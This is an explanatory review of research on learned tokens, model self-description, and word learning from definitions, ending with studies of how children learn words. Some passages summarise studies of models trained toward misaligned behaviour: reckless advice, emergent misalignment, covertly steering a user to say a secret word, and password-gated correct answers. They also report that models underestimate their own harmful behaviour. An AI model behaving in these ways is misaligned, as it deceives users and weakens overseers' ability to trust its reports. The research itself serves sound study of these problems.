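On average, the long descriptions closed 83% of the gap, compared with 92% for the tokens themselves. The most common synonym closed 25% and the best one 39%. The last figure is somewhat generous, because the best synonym was chosen from up to ten words after they were scored. Scores above 100% also raise the average for long descriptions, which would fall to 78% if those scores were counted as 100%.

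A sensible synonym can score badly on this test. "Detailed" is a reasonable word for a long answer, but when asked for a detailed answer, Gemma wrote 733 words on average, slightly fewer than its default of 778. Its ordinary answers are already detailed, so the request added little. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model misunderstood its token.

### Traces of the starting word

Some of the synonyms seem to describe the word a token started from instead of the concept it learned. The clearest case is the "like" token, whose synonyms, such as "solitary" and "lone", fit its starting word, "single". Gemma also wrote in its longer descriptions that the token's answers contained "a single, focused thought or idea". In one reply it began to discuss "single" as an interesting word, while using "like" in the way it had learned from the token.

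"Exact" and "precise" could be traces of "accurate", the starting word of the token for short answers, which is also on the list. This case is weaker, because people might well call a brief answer exact or precise. Still, asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap, so a synonym can get a fairly good plug-in score here simply by being close to the starting word.

The second single-sentence token also started from "accurate". In one questionnaire reply, Gemma gave an example of an "accurate" answer, "as you requested", although the request contained only the token. Other replies described the answers as exact or verbatim quotes, which none of the training instructions had asked for.

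The first five words on the list for refusal concern failure ("ineffective", "unproductive", "inefficient", "nonfunctional" and "deficient"), and they closed between 15% and 44% of the gap. The other five ("element", "component", "part", "unit" and "segment") closed 9% at most. They have little to do with refusing, but they are plausible associations of "single", the starting word. The synonyms for flattery may combine the meanings of flattery and "single", since "unrivaled" and "unique" can be compliments and also describe something that stands alone.

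This explanation is only an interpretation of the published lists, and the synonyms for the long-answer token show no such trace. If a "like" token were retrained from a different starting word, such as "purple", and still produced "solitary", the explanation would be wrong.

Africa and Holmes ran a related check on their token for reckless sports advice, whose embedding started as a copy of the one for "thing". They collected 90 one-word descriptions of the token from each of three models, and another 90 of an untrained copy of "thing". All 90 of Gemma's descriptions of the untrained copy were "object", as were 77 of Qwen's. After training, "object" was no longer among either model's most frequent answers, and the embedding had moved far from "thing". OLMo's most frequent answers, however, were still "entity" and "object".

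The models sometimes described a token poorly even after it had lost the trace of its starting word. Qwen's most frequent answer was "imbalance", and "risky", "careless" and "negligence" each appeared three or four times. Gemma's answers were mostly "understand", "lied" and "succeed", none of which concerns danger, yet Gemma could use the token to recognise reckless answers almost perfectly. So a poor self-description is weak evidence that a token hasn't captured its concept.

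Africa and Holmes also tried "dangerous" as the starting word. They trained the model further, using the token to label reckless advice, then tested whether requests for dangerous advice in ordinary English made the model misbehave more generally. In Gemma, 23% of answers to such requests were misaligned, compared with 8% or less when the token had started from "thing". A starting word can evidently affect behaviour as well as descriptions, though here the further training had also changed the model.

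Park and colleagues started their tokens from "general", but the synonyms they report show no sign of it. For "~kidmode", Mistral gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". For "~short", it gave "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct". "Momentary" and "fleeting" describe a short time, though the training was about answers with few words. Mistral may have reached "brief" from the token and then listed other synonyms of "brief". If so, some items on such lists reflect the associations of an English word rather than the token.

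Mistral also made up words. When Park and colleagues asked about "~kidmode" answers, it sometimes called them "Mutexpoitary" or "Poornessily", and it explained the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to write the token itself, which it had rarely seen in answers during training. The explanation of "poornessily" is right, unlike the one for "lack", but nobody has reported whether asking for a "poornessily" answer has any effect, as asking for a "lack" answer did.

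### Bad descriptions with good scores

The highest-scoring description in the table, at 127%, is a poor one. Hewitt and colleagues made the training data for wrong answers by asking a stronger model for answers that were factually wrong, fatally flawed or otherwise incorrect. Gemini instead summarized the questionnaire as instructions for Gemma to reply with a randomly selected word or a string of characters, avoid complete sentences, and include misspellings.

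With this instruction, Gemma's answers scored 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.6 for the training answers and 7.8 for the token. A random word is a wrong answer to most questions. The scoring rule measured only wrongness, so neither it nor the plug-in evaluation that relied on it could distinguish nonsense from a plausible falsehood. AxBench's scoring also counts fluency, so it would probably have distinguished them.

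When asked for an instruction that would cause its behaviour, Gemma suggested answering every question with a word from a list of random words that included "banana", "purple" and "algorithm". But every question in the questionnaire ended with a request for a "~wrong" answer, so if the token works, Gemma should describe it falsely. The questionnaire therefore can't show whether Gemma misunderstood the token or followed it. Asking about the token without requesting an answer in its style would avoid this conflict, though the token might then not act as it did in training.

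A description can also score higher than the token by being more extreme. Given the long description for short answers, Gemma wrote 22.6 words on average, compared with 54 with the token and 90 in the training answers. The description scored 110% and the token 105%, because the formula gives higher scores to answers that go further in the right direction. But the description overstates the token's effect, since it leads to answers less than half as long. Comparing the description's answers directly with the token's would count this difference as an error.

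Even a perfect match on one score would not reveal shortcuts. If a token meant both "brief" and "blunt" but the model described it only as "brief", an evaluation that counts words could give the token and the description the same score.

It is also unclear how much of the long descriptions comes from Gemma's account of itself. Its replies about the "like" token were full of "like" and "you know", but none mentioned using the word often. Gemini's summary still included an instruction to use such fillers often. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini got this from the wording of the replies. Without that instruction, the description might have scored much less than 32%.

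Something similar may have happened with flattery. When asked what the token's answers were like, Gemma described an "almost robotic" formality in one reply and a playful way of avoiding direct replies in the other two. Two of the three replies also praised the user's brilliance. Gemma came close to describing flattery only in response to the questions about sentiment, for example by promising "playful admiration". Gemini's summary began with an instruction to compliment the user warmly, which it could have taken from either Gemma's descriptions or the praise itself.

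One way to separate these sources would be to show Gemini only ordinary answers that Gemma produced with the token, none of them about the token's meaning, and ask for an instruction that would reproduce them. If that instruction scored as well as the one from the questionnaire, Gemma's self-descriptions would have contributed nothing to the result.

### When models describe their training accurately

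Experiments that retrain the model itself give better evidence that models can report what they have learned. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as taking risky gambles or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour to them. The models could later identify the behaviour with no examples in the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues point out that most of those tests required a structured answer or measured the probability of a chosen word such as "risky". Descriptions of learned tokens are free text, which leaves more room for detail and for made-up content.

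Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with much smaller changes to the models. In one, they trained a model to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain one, then asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" In another, the model had to get a user to say a particular word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first.

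Adding a single fitted vector to the activations at one layer was enough to produce correct reports. The model identified its preference for risk every time, its insecure code 87% of the time, and the secret word 66% of the time when it was "ring" and 61% when it was "spring". A learned token is also a single vector, although it enters through the input, so its small size doesn't necessarily prevent a model from describing it.

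The ability was specific to each behaviour. The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other produced correct reports at most 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models have no unified self-awareness. A simpler mechanism could also explain the results. A vector that makes a model more likely to choose riskier gambles may also make the word "risk" more probable in its answers about preferences, without the model observing its own behaviour.

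*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tests whether models' reports about themselves stay accurate when their behaviour changes twice. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on false trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in unrelated conversations. They then trained the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with the measured harm. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.79, where 1 would mean that both ranked the versions in the same order.

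The ratings were a less reliable measure of how far the models had recovered. After the second round of training, the trivia models still scored 0.43 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, but they rated themselves at 0.14. The gap was mainly in the two smaller models. The high ratings are also hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to give harmful answers may choose words like "evil" whatever the subject. Asking it to rate another model would show whether it gives high ratings only to itself.

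Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made that kind of comparison for models with no special training. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations and asked each model to predict its own results. In one evaluation, for example, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many academic subjects. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, which is close to no relationship.

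Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour even better (0.35). The models apparently relied on a general idea of how AI systems behave. They consistently gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

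Blandfort and Pawar also found a higher correlation when an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, made the predictions (0.28) than when a model made them from the same record of its own past results (0.19). This makes it more plausible that Gemini's reading of Gemma's behaviour explains much of the long descriptions' success.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the questions differ in difficulty. Bozoukov and colleagues asked about one large change that training had just made, and a one-word answer was enough. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict in which situations a behaviour would be more or less common. Similarly, a model may be able to report that a learned token makes its answers short, but not whether it also makes them blunt or on which kinds of question the token fails.

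Models' self-reports also match some types of behaviour better than others. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' answers to a questionnaire with human ratings of their behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09, but for verbosity it was 0.40. Length may be easier to report than most traits, which would fit the high scores of the descriptions for short and single-sentence answers.

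Contreras also found that on one trait, responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with the ratings of other language models (0.53) than with those of people (0.18). This is a reason for caution about the plug-in scores for flattery, refusal and wrongness, where one Gemini model wrote the instruction and another graded the answers. Similarities in how the two models apply these concepts could have raised the scores without matching human judgement.

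Asking a model would again reveal a shortcut only if the model could accurately report what it would have done otherwise. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests models on such questions, including whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Even the strongest models fail on some simple cases. In one, two models answered that an edit would make no difference, but it changed the answer from 623 to 622. Training improved the scores, but the results of transferring it between models suggest that the models became better at predicting behaviour rather than gaining special access to its causes.

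A model could also be trained to describe its learned tokens. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) retrains many copies of a model, each to show a known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. It then trains one small add-on that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. The same approach might work for learned tokens, but the add-on, like the translator for soft prompts, could learn to name the intended concept regardless of what the vector had picked up. Its training set would need to include tokens shown to have learned a shortcut, with the shortcut as the correct answer.

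## Words learned from a few sentences or definitions

Self-verbalization turns a learned token into ordinary words. Researchers have also done the reverse, producing an embedding for an unfamiliar word from its definition or from a few sentences that contain it. These sources provide far less material than the hundreds of example answers used in neologism learning, but people meet most new words this way.

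This research began because words that appear only a few times in a model's training text get poor embeddings, though they can matter a great deal in technical writing. Most methods from before 2025 are now of historical interest, but their tests show how a vector can score well without capturing the word's meaning.

### The chimera test

A fair test of word learning needs a word that nobody knows. Lazaridou, Marelli and Baroni (2017), in *Multimodal word meaning induction from minimal exposure to natural text*, used invented concepts called chimeras, each a mix of two related things, such as a buffalo and an elephant. They took ordinary sentences about either thing and replaced its name with a made-up word. People read a few of these sentences and rated how similar the new thing was to several familiar ones.

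One chimera, the "valtuor", mixes cucumber and celery. In one passage, the first sentence puts valtuor in a sandwich with canned sardines, and the second mentions it alongside low-fat dairy products and heart disease. The average similarity ratings for this passage were 3.00 for rhubarb, 2.86 for onion, 2.14 for strawberry, 1.71 for cushion, 1.43 for pear and 1.29 for limousine (Herbelot and Baroni, 2017, *High-risk learning*).

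A model reads the same passage and computes a vector for the new word. The word's similarity to each familiar thing is measured by how close their vectors are in direction. The score is the rank correlation between these similarities and people's ratings, averaged over all passages. It is 1 if the model always ranks the familiar things in the same order as people do, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

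Lazaridou and colleagues tested a model that adds up the vectors of the words around the new one. They concluded that people learn efficiently from such short passages and that the model behaves much as people do. When Herbelot and Baroni ran the test with vectors learned from text alone, this method scored 0.34 with two sentences and 0.41 with six.

Even a much higher score would not prove that a vector had captured the chimera's meaning. A vector that meant only "food" would be equally close to the four foods and equally far from the cushion and the limousine. It would score 0.62 on the valtuor passage, although it could not distinguish rhubarb from strawberries.

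The ratings may be unreliable. People rated the valtuor as more like a cushion than a pear. All six averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. The ratings are also the only standard for a correct answer, so if the sardine sandwich misleads people and the model in the same way, the model's score goes up.

### Placing a word from its definition

Herbelot and Baroni also devised a test with a known answer. They used Word2Vec, a small network that learns one vector for each word by predicting the words around it. The known answer was the vector Word2Vec had learned for a word, such as "insulin", from all of Wikipedia. They set that vector aside and had Word2Vec learn a new one from only the Wikipedia sentence that defines insulin as a hormone from the pancreas. Then they ranked all 259,376 words in the vocabulary by closeness to the new vector and looked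 up the position of the old one.

Ordinary Word2Vec failed completely, with a median rank of 111,012 over 300 words. Its small step size suits words that it will meet many times, not once. Herbelot and Baroni's version, Nonce2Vec, starts from the sum of the vectors of the known words in the sentence. It then changes only the new word's vector, as later methods do with learned tokens, and takes very large steps that soon shrink:

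α_t = α₀ · e^(−t/70),

where t is the number of steps so far. The first step size is 40 times the usual one (1 instead of 0.025), and after 70 steps it has fallen to 37% of that. This improved the median rank to 623. But just adding up the context words, leaving out function words such as "the", gave 861, so the starting point did most of the work.

On the chimeras, Nonce2Vec did no better overall than adding up the context words' vectors. Herbelot and Baroni suggest that the large early steps let the first sentences largely determine the vector, even though those sentences may reveal little about the word. *An Attention-Based Model for Predicting Contextual Informativeness and Curriculum Learning Applications* (2022) later reported that Nonce2Vec was much more sensitive to its settings than Word2Vec. The learning rate that gave the best ranks did worse on a second measure.

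Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018), in *A La Carte Embedding*, found a method that needs no such settings. Adding up vectors exaggerates a few directions that all words tend to share, so they learned a matrix A to correct for this. For each known word w, let v_w be its existing vector and u_w the sum of the vectors around it, averaged over all the places where it occurs. They chose A to minimise

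Σ_w ‖v_w − A·u_w‖².

The vector for a new word is then A·u_new, which takes one multiplication and no fitting.

Suppose the average context vector is (10, 0.5) for "insulin" and (10, −0.5) for "piano". The first number is large for every word and only the second distinguishes these two, so the vectors point in almost the same direction. A matrix that divides the first number by ten and doubles the second turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

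Khodak and colleagues compared the methods on both tests:

| Method | Definitions: median rank | Chimeras: 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 6 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 111,012 | 0.146 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Adding up all context words | 3,381 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.360 |
| Adding up, no function words | 861 | 0.338 | 0.362 | 0.408 |
| Nonce2Vec | 623 | 0.332 | 0.367 | 0.389 |
| À la carte | 165.5 | 0.363 | 0.384 | 0.394 |

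The best method depends on the test. À la carte is far ahead on definitions, but with six chimera sentences it does slightly worse than adding up word vectors without function words. Khodak and colleagues note that they trained the matrix to reproduce existing vectors rather than human judgements.

The matrix also does little to keep shortcut features out of the vector, because it learns to discount only what the contexts of nearly all words share. If the few available sentences about insulin all happen to mention mice, the vector will still encode mice along with the hormone.

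A median rank of 165.5 means that for a typical word, well over a hundred other words were closer to the new vector than the right one was. Even a rank of 1 would show only that the new vector lies near the word's original vector. For Word2Vec, lying near the original is almost the same as sharing its meaning, because these tests use only the distances between vectors. This isn't true of a frozen language model, as the misleading soft prompts showed.

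### A network that produces embeddings

Later language models such as BERT, which represent each word according to the sentence it appears in, still had trouble with rare words. Schick and Schütze called them "a major problem" in the title of a 2020 paper. *WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark they introduced as a probe of what a model knows about the properties of rare words. A model could score well on such a probe and still have large gaps in its knowledge. For example, it might know that a kumquat is a fruit but nothing that distinguishes it from a lime.

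Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024), in *CoLLEGe*, trained a separate network to produce embeddings for a frozen Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

1. A frozen model similar to BERT reads each example sentence with the new word blanked out.
2. A small trainable network processes the output and averages it, first over each sentence and then over all the sentences.
3. Two more trainable layers turn the average into two vectors, one for reading the new token and one for predicting when it comes next.
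4. During training, Llama predicts another passage that contains the token, and the trainable parts adjust to reduce its error.

The training words come from ordinary text, so the researchers could also compare Llama's behaviour with the token and with the real word. The total loss is

L = L⁺ + L⁻ + L_cos + L_mse.

L⁺ is the prediction error on a passage that contains the token, and L⁻ is the error on one that does not. The other two terms penalise differences from the internal vectors and predictions that Llama produces with the real word. Teehan and colleagues added L⁻ because their first embeddings had much larger norms than usual. They suspected that the network was making the token too prominent because every training passage contained it.

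They tested the method on 44 vocabulary questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, replacing every answer choice with a new token. Llama got 75% right with the real words, and guessing would give about 8%. It got 35% with embeddings produced from one sentence per word, and 44.5% with embeddings produced from four. It got 21.8% when the tokens had random embeddings and the four sentences were in the prompt instead.

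Fitting each embedding by one or two steps of gradient descent gave 6.8%, or 3 of the 44 questions, regardless of the example sentences. The vectors probably barely changed in so few steps. Teehan and colleagues found that many more steps made the results worse, but they had at most four sentences per word, so this finding is weak evidence about tokens fitted to hundreds of examples.

Llama's definitions of the new tokens suggest what the embeddings had encoded. Three example sentences applied "the real McCoy" to a grandmother's apple pie, some artisanal cheeses and a painting in a museum. In each sentence the genuine item was also excellent, and Llama defined the token as "the most beautiful or perfect specimen of its kind". Excellence was a shortcut feature that displaced authenticity, even though two of the sentences mentioned imitations or replicas. After one sentence about a surgeon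 moving the omentum aside, Llama defined the omentum, a fold of tissue in the abdomen, as a surgical procedure.

When an embedding contained too little information, Llama tended to give one of a few stock definitions unrelated to the word, most often "a person who is not a member of a particular group or class".

### One placeholder for every new word

*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Minnow, a method that uses the same placeholder token for every new word instead of giving each word its own embedding. The model must infer the word's meaning from the surrounding sentences each time. During training, it reads sentences in which the placeholder replaces a word such as "ski" and learns to predict the next sentence that uses it. Practice on 15,821 words, called meta-training, is meant to teach the model a general skill of learning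 words from context.

In Llama-3 8B, this training changed only the embeddings of two tokens, the placeholder and a separator between sentences. The placeholder is therefore a learned token too, and its intended concept is something like "a word whose meaning these sentences show".

In the main test, the model saw four sentences for each of four unfamiliar words and had to decide which of the words a further sentence contained. The original Llama was right 78% of the time with the made-up word "dax" in place of the real one, and Minnow raised this to 87%. But when Wang and colleagues deleted the new word from all the sentences, the original model still scored 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of its success therefore didn't require a new word. The model can often choose correctly by matching topics, because a sentence about a boiling cauldron resembles other sentences about boiling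 cauldrons.

Eisenschlos and colleagues had avoided this shortcut by using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The researchers replaced these two verbs with the invented words "plest" and "sparn" and supplied their definitions. Both sentences have the same topic, so each pair isolates the meaning of the verb.

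The researchers tested PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. On one of their two sets of sentences, it scored 52% without the definitions, close to guessing, and 79% with them. With the original words it scored 96%. When they gave the new definitions to familiar words, accuracy was 3 points lower than with invented words on that set and 8 points lower on the other. The old meanings probably interfered, much as a starting word can leave a trace in a learned token.

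Wang and colleagues removed the topic shortcut by testing grammar with unrelated sentences. The model had to infer from "A ⟨new token⟩ needs two people" and "She ⟨new token⟩ at the group" that the first new word was a noun and the second a verb, then choose which one fitted a sentence about a colonel and a hotel. Minnow raised average accuracy across six pairs of word classes from 64% to 83%. This is better evidence that the model learned something about the word itself, but a word's class is only a small part of its meaning.

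When the Minnow model wrote new sentences, they often fit the new word's general theme but not its specific meaning. For a chimera of a cello and a bagpipe, it used the word as the name of a piece's first movement, followed by a minuet and a rondo. For a chimera of an alligator and a rattlesnake, it described an animal with a thick, black coat. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred Minnow's chimera sentences to the original Llama's by 55% to 42%. But with the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, it preferred the original's by 52% to 36%.

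### A token fitted to definitions of "hallucinations"

In January 2026, Sastre and Rosá tested whether definitions alone could give a token a meaning that changes a model's behavior. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. They replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with a new token, froze Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the token's embedding to improve the model's predictions of the paragraphs. The training included no questions and no examples of good or bad answers.

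They then asked the model 1,000 general-knowledge questions under the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant", followed by "Generate ⟨new token⟩", "Do not generate ⟨new token⟩" or nothing. For comparison, they also tried the negative instruction with the ordinary word "hallucinations" in place of the new token, with and without the 20 paragraphs in front of it. A Gemini model sorted the replies. Precision here is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

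| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Token asserted | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| Token negated | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Ordinary word negated | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| Ordinary word negated, with definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

Asserting the token raised the share of hallucinated answers by 2.5 points, and negating it lowered the share by 6.8 points. Sastre and Rosá take this as evidence that the token had internalised the concept. The standard error of a difference between two samples of this size is about 2 points, so the rise could be due to chance, but the fall is unlikely to be.

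But the model hallucinated less because it answered fewer questions, and its remaining answers were no more reliable. With nothing added, it attempted 538 questions and got 251 right. With the token negated, it attempted 395 and got 176 right. Dropping 143 attempts at random would have removed about 67 correct answers and 76 hallucinated ones. Correct answers actually fell by 75 and hallucinated ones by 68, so the model was no better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold.

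The token may not be at fault. The ordinary word cut hallucinated answers further, to 19.1%, but also by increasing non-answers, and adding the full definitions didn't improve precision either. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model cannot tell in advance which of its answers will be wrong. If so, even a model that understood the concept perfectly would only become more cautious in general, and we can't tell from the negated token whether the model understands it.

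Asserting the token and negating it both produced more non-answers, whereas negating a token that simply meant "abstain" should produce fewer. Asserting it also reduced precision by 12 points. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, and a tendency to abstain would not explain it. The token therefore seems to carry some information about wrong answers. The model may be able to answer badly when told to, even if it can't recognise its own mistakes.

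It is less clear that the token means hallucination rather than something broader, such as "bad answer". When Sastre and Rosá asserted it, correct answers fell by 8.6 points but hallucinated ones rose by only 2.5. The rest were non-answers, which included irrelevant replies and repeated questions as well as admissions of ignorance. Questions about people who never existed could help separate the two meanings, because a token for hallucination should produce confident, invented biographies, while one for bad answers might produce rambling.

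Another control would put an unrelated learned token into "Do not generate ⟨new token⟩". If non-answers rose just as much, the sentence would be causing them regardless of what the token meant.

Comparing the negated token with the full definitions also shows that a plug-in evaluation based only on totals can miss differences in the model's answers. The two gave nearly the same totals in every category, but their agreement on individual questions was low (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For example, when asked who flew a plane called L'Oiseau Blanc, the model wrongly named Antoine de Saint-Exupéry with the token but correctly named Charles Nungesser with the definitions.

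### A token that outperformed its word

Sastre and Rosá fitted another token to eight definitions of recasting, a technique in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. Llama acted as an English tutor and responded to 306 answers based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained mistakes. People then classified its responses.

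| Instruction | Recasts of mistakes | Explicit corrections of mistakes | Any correction of a faultless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of correcting | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Token asserted | 62% | 26% | 54% |
| Token negated | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Ordinary word asserted | 17% | 78% | 70% |
| Ordinary word asserted, with definitions | 94% | 6% | 90% |

Two instructions told the model to correct mistakes using the technique, and differed only in whether they named it with the token or the word "recasting". The model mostly recast the mistakes when given the token, but not when given the word. This is the clearest evidence in the study that definitions can give a token a meaning the model does not get from the ordinary word.

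Negating the token gave a less specific result. Recasts barely decreased, while explicit corrections fell from 24% to 8%. The negative instruction also mentioned correcting mistakes, so the model may have treated it as a request to leave mistakes alone.

Putting the definitions in the prompt produced the most recasts, but the model then neglected other instructions. It asked a follow-up question, as instructed, only 63% of the time, compared with 98% with the token. It also repeated many answers that contained no errors. This over-correction was less common with the token but still affected more than half of the error-free answers.

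### A theme without its details

Sastre and Rosá's token for the invented Austral Tower captured the theme of its article but not the details. In a sentence that should have ended with the tower's city, Llama assigned a higher probability to Buenos Aires than to Montevideo, the right answer. It also generated almost the same joke about the Austral Tower as about the Eiffel Tower.

Some of the model's apparent successes are weak evidence of what the token means to it. Asked to complete the analogy "Montevideo is to [the token] as New York is to...", the model correctly answered with the Statue of Liberty. But it could have done so if the token meant only "landmark", and the mention of New York might have been enough by itself.

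The vector had enough room for a few names and dates. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, put one new vector in front of a text and trained it until the frozen model could reproduce that text. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector could store up to 1,568 tokens with more than 99% accuracy. The vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, and a token from the model's vocabulary needs at most about 17 bits, so in theory the vector could hold more than 3,800 tokens.

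The whole article, however, was far too long for one vector to store. Training also favored the general theme over details, because the theme helps with predictions throughout the article. A detail such as an architect's name takes up only a few tokens, so learning it hardly reduces the loss. Sastre and Rosá also made only three passes over the article, compared with hundreds for the definitions of hallucinations.

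### Low loss without a concept

Kuratov and colleagues repeated the experiment with fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, to check that the model was not just recalling books from its training, and found the same limit. They also tried random sequences of words, and a single vector still stored up to 792 tokens. The vector brought the training loss close to zero even though a random sequence has no topic or concept to represent. A low training loss is therefore no evidence that a token stands for anything beyond the text used to fit it.

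The position of such a vector is also a poor guide to its content. Kuratov and colleagues fitted a vector to each short text several times, from different random starting points. Vectors for the same text rarely pointed in very similar directions, and were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. The model always made errors at some points on the straight line between two vectors for the same text.

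Memorisation is a greater risk with small training sets than with large ones. In neologism learning, Hewitt and colleagues trained a token for short answers on 2,100 answers of about 90 words each, or roughly 190,000 words in total. These experiments suggest that is far more than one vector can hold, though it could still retain some recurring phrases. The 20 definitions of hallucinations probably total less than 2,000 words, since the two published paragraphs have about 90 words each.

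Sastre and Rosá expected differing definitions to prevent memorisation by placing conflicting demands on the vector. For the hallucinations token, however, they trained for 200 passes over the separate paragraphs, then 200 more over all of them joined into one text. The joined text always continues in the same way, which largely removes the conflict. Prompting the model with the token alone to see whether it reproduces the paragraphs would help show how much of them the vector had memorised.

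## How psychologists test what a new word means to a child or a dog

A low loss shows only that a learned token fits the text used to train it. Similarly, a child who fetches the right object after hearing a new word gives only weak evidence of what the word means to them, because they have responded correctly once, in one situation. Psychologists have spent decades devising tests that show what, if anything, the child takes the word to mean.

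### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess, then tries the word on other occasions and notes when people agree.

These trials can rule out "white" and "animal", because some white things and some animals aren't rabbits. But Quine also considered meanings such as "undetached rabbit parts". Wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached rabbit parts, and anyone who points at one points at the other. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the local words for "this" and "same", and a different translation of those words would make the answers fit "undetached rabbit parts" again. Quine concluded that no amount of observed behaviour can settle what "gavagai" refers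 to.

This deeper problem matters little for a learned token. If the token's meaning is its effect on the model across all inputs, two meanings that never lead to different behaviour are the same. A token for brief, blunt answers has a more ordinary problem, which is that brief, polite answers exist but the training examples include none.

Children regularly hear new words in situations that fit many possible meanings. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagine a child who hears "dog" when a Dalmatian runs by. The word could mean all Dalmatians, all animals, all spotted things, all running things or all dogs except Labradors. Hearing a Labrador called a dog, or learning that a spotted cow isn't one, would rule out some of these meanings, but children often guess correctly without such evidence.

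### One request for a chromium tray

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, studied how much children learn from a passing remark. They picked olive green, which most of the children called green or brown, and named it "chromium". A nursery-school teacher would ask a child for one of two trays, one olive and one red, by saying, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could choose the right tray without attending to the new word, because "not the red one" was enough to identify it.

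Nineteen three-year-olds heard one such request, and a research assistant tested them seven to ten days later. After a gap of ten weeks they heard two more requests and took the tests again. Each test examined a different part of the word's meaning:

- The assistant asked for "the chromium one" from nine colours, to see whether the word picked out olive.
- The children named olive themselves, to see whether they had stopped calling it green or brown.
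- They answered whether chromium was a colour, along with the same question about "pink", "cold" and "tearval", an invented word they had not heard before.
- They sorted coloured strips into matching boxes, to see whether they could tell olive from similar colours.

After a single request, 8 of the 19 children pointed to olive, but so did 30% of a control group that had never heard the word, presumably because olive looked like the odd one out. After all three requests, the number rose to 10. Carey and Bartlett also scored the children more leniently, giving credit to those who treated the word as a synonym or confused similar shades. The children then scored 63% and the control group 35%, a difference that still isn't statistically significant by the usual standard.

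The other tests gave somewhat better evidence. By the second round, 67% of the children with a stable name for olive had changed it, compared with 27% of a control group. Of the twelve children who understood the questions about colour words, six accepted "chromium" and rejected "tearval".

Only one child passed every test in the second round and also produced the word. Eight showed no sign of learning. Two seemed to know that olive had its own name but couldn't supply it, and one of them said "I forgot". Three knew that "chromium" was a colour word and pointed to olive, but still called olive by its old name. Two treated "chromium" as another word for green, although after the first request one of them had called olive "crum" and passed the other tests of the word.

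Later accounts often overstate the result. Xu and Tenenbaum write that some five weeks later, about half of the children remembered which colour the word named. In the original study, about half had learned *something* about the word or about olive. Swingley (2010), in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning*, writes that fewer than one in ten appeared to have linked the word to olive.

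Children who knew nine or more colour words did no better than those who knew four or fewer. But Carey and Bartlett cite a 1978 dissertation by Rice on children who knew no colour words. These children needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" for red objects, and after 1,000 trials four of the 11 still could not distinguish red from green in her task. Children may learn a new colour word easily only once they have learned that words can name colours.

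Saying a colour word isn't good evidence of knowing what it means, either. *The Enigma of Number* describes how young children use colour words in familiar phrases such as "yellow banana" but can't pick out new objects by colour. Some learned tokens are similarly tied to the sentence used to train them.

### Choosing an object and remembering its name

Carey and Bartlett called the quick, partial learning at the first encounter with a word "fast mapping". Swingley explains that later researchers made the task much easier by teaching words more directly, shortening or removing the delay, offering only two choices and mostly using names of objects. High scores in such studies show that children can work out what a speaker means, but are weaker evidence of what they remember.

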